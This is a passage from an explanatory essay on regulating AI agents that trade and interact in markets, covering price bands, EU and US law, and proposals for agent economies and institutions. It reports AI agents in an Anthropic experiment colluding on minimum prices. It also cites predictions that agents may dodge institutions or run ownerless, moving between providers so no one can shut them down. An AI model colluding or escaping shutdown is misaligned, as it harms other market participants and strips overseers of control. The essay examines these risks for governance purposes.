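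As of early December 2026, the price bands remain in force alongside separate rules for the whole market. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, so a fall as large as the one in 2010 would now trigger a halt. Regulation 38.255 requires futures exchanges to have their own controls, including pauses or halts (CFTC, 2020).

Overnight trading will be the next test of price bands. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) reports that five exchanges have conditional approval to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays, with a start planned for 6 December. Night trading makes up only about 0.9% of share volume, but it grew by 359% in a year. The SEC (2026) has approved price bands for these hours, to be introduced in phases. Because fewer traders are active at night, a single large order can move the price further, so a band that works well during the day may cause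 needless halts.

### What the law covers outside the exchanges

Most markets have no central venue that handles every order, so regulating the agents in them depends more on general law. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on AI, but its duties fall mainly on whoever provides or uses a particular model or system. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* compares this to bank regulation before the financial crisis, when regulators examined each bank but neglected the financial system as a whole.

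The comparison is fair but slightly too harsh. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with *systemic risk* must assess and reduce the large-scale risks that its use may create. The Act's preamble includes the effects of interaction and tool use among these risks, and the accompanying code of practice includes collusion with other AI systems. A provider should therefore consider how its model behaves in a group. But the Act doesn't make anyone responsible for testing whether agents built on different companies' models cause harm together, or for supervising the market where they meet.

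The Act's rule on identification is also narrow. Article 50 requires the makers of AI systems that deal directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require the makers to inform websites or other firms' agents.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further by requiring courts, when they decide whether a product is defective, to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, including through a connection between them. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. This could help someone injured by two robots that were each safe alone. But the directive covers harm to people, such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so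 a firm that loses money because two pricing agents colluded can't claim under it.

Competition law covers collusion if there is an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies. Both allow a firm to watch its rivals' prices and respond to them independently. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is liable for illegal pricing even if an algorithm set the price.

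These rules fit some of the experiments better than others. The sellers in Anthropic's experiment agreed on minimum prices over a private channel, which the law forbids people to do. The sellers that matched prices through public listings are a harder case, because they exchanged no promises. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy. It defines a shared algorithm as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. Two shops whose agents run on the same language model might meet this definition, but a court would still have to find a conspiracy.

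Mint's *Agentic AI can run amok* raises the opposite worry, that existing legal doctrine may apply too broadly, and calls for records of who deployed which agent. If a court could find a firm guilty just because its prices matched its competitors', the firm could be punished for what its agent learned by itself. A record of the agent's instructions would help a court distinguish a firm that told its agent to avoid price wars from one that told it only to sell stock.

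Official guidance on AI agents is mostly voluntary. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises firms to limit what an agent can access, keep named people accountable for it, and test and monitor it. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) compared this framework with the AI Act and three others, including work on agent standards at NIST, the US standards body. Ruan judged them broadly adequate for agents that one organisation controls. But some of their provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human in charge, and even together the frameworks wouldn't provide institutions for agents that meet across the internet.

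### Designing an economy for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose building those institutions before the agents need them. They use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked markets where agents trade with one another, and *permeability* for how far events inside it can affect the human economy outside. They expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless people intervene, and warn that an event like the crash of 2010 could then affect ordinary life.

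One way to limit the damage is to give agents their own currency and regulate how it converts into money. Suppose the warehouse robots bid for charging slots in credits, and the operator exchanges at most £1,000 worth of credits per firm per day. A faulty bidding program could then ruin a night's charging plan, but it couldn't empty the firm's bank account. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to buy things for people. They also note that no single actor controls how permeable the economy is. If one firm lets its agents spend real money freely, its rivals may feel they have to do the same.

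Their second proposal, meant to promote fairness, would give each user the same budget of credits. The users' agents would use these credits to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The aim, which comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that after the auction no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent may still bid better with the same budget.

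*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that provides some evidence for this. Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees, and in some runs each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 with the weaker agent and $65 with the stronger one. People with the weaker agent gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings as people with the stronger one. They had no reason to complain to a regulator, because they couldn't tell what a better agent would have obtained.

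For agents that operate across several markets, Tomašev and colleagues suggest credentials, registration and monitoring. They also want the system to trace credit along a chain of agents, so that if one agent answers a question with help from three others, each receives a share of the reward. The same records could help trace harm back along the chain.

Market design can reduce the need for such tracing. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate ever faster, as trading programs did, because the quickest may get the best deal. A *batch auction* weakens this incentive by collecting orders for a short interval and then executing them all at a single price. An order that arrives a thousandth of a second earlier gains nothing unless the interval ends in between. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, lists slower price discovery among the drawbacks of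 batching. Aldridge also finds that the protocols for commerce between agents still lack a layer for deciding who gets scarce goods.

Baronchelli is more concerned with who makes the rules. People authorise their agents to bargain, but nobody authorises the going price or standard contract that thousands of agents converge on. Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with no one able to settle disputes between platforms, and would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in financial markets. With the price bands, for example, the exchanges propose changes, a central processor calculates the limits, and the SEC can refuse a change, as it did in 2024. In the warehouse, one body could keep the register of robots, another could read the cameras, and a third could hear appeals. If one firm did all this and also ran its own robots,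 it could study its rivals' routes, fine those rivals and reject their appeals.

Ruan offers a much more detailed plan, based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every lasting society must perform four functions:

- **Adaptation:** obtaining resources and putting them to use, as an economy does.
- **Goal attainment:** making collective decisions and carrying them out, as a government does.
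- **Integration:** deciding who belongs, setting shared rules and settling disputes.
- **Latency:** preserving the society's values and passing them on.

Ruan divides each of the four functions into the same four, which gives 16 institutions. Integration, for instance, needs one institution to enforce the rules and another to judge disputes. Human values are meant to shape the shared rules. These rules limit what those in power may decide, and their decisions limit what agents may trade.

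Ruan split the 16 institutions into 64 smaller functions and looked for them in the public record of OpenClaw, open-source software that people use to run agents on their own machines. At most 19% of the functions were present. Most of these were technical infrastructure, and nothing coordinated them. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, had over 770,000 registered agents, and a breach there exposed 1.5 million access tokens. Ruan argues that it is easier to add institutions now, while the agents' habits are still simple.

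The count measures whether institutions exist, but nobody has tested whether agents with more institutions do less harm. In 2010 the US markets had regulators, courts, identities for traders and rules against manipulation, but they still crashed, partly because nothing prevented a trade at one cent. Ruan accepts that the plan is a specification rather than a prediction, and that agents may treat institutions as obstacles to get around.

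### Who gains power, and who escapes?

Whoever runs the register can decide who takes part in the market. Even where powers are divided, the people affected may have little say. In 2019 an association of investment funds complained to the SEC that the committee in charge of the price bands represented the exchanges but not funds or brokers. Some individuals who wrote to the SEC about the 2023 proposal feared that exchanges could use narrower bands to control prices.

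Records that make agents traceable also expose their owners. A log of every bid reveals a firm's strategy, and a personal assistant's log may reveal its user's health or debts. US share and options markets already have such a log, the Consolidated Audit Trail. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to include most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth in it. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) describes further changes, which save an estimated $50 million to $70 million a year and let the exchanges delete data older than three years. These changes protect privacy but make slow investigations harder. US authorities took nearly five years to bring the case against Sarao, though it concerned futures and so used other records.

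Identification and record-keeping also favour large firms. If registration, audits and insurance cost £50,000 a year, they add £5 to each delivery for a firm that makes 10,000 deliveries a year and 5 pence for one that makes a million. A regulator could reduce this advantage by exempting agents that can do little harm, such as those with a low spending limit. The limit would have to apply to the combined spending of all an owner's agents, because otherwise the owner could split one large agent into 100 small ones.

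The most serious weakness is jurisdiction. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) describes AI governance as a patchwork of national rules and company policies, in which responsibility is divided when several systems jointly produce an outcome. US authorities could prosecute Sarao because Britain extradited him, and the Chicago exchange could fine Hertshten because the firm traded there. An owner who stays in an uncooperative country and needs nothing from the market has little to fear from either method.

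Some agents may have no owner. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts agents that pay for their own computing and move between providers, so that no one person can switch them off. A regulator could still act against the companies that rent them computers or process their payments, as the SEC acts through brokers. It could also require a deposit, since an agent that pays its own bills needs money and may therefore respond to a fine. The deposit would deter an agent from breaking a market's rules only if the agent needed that market, and a copy running in another country might not need it.
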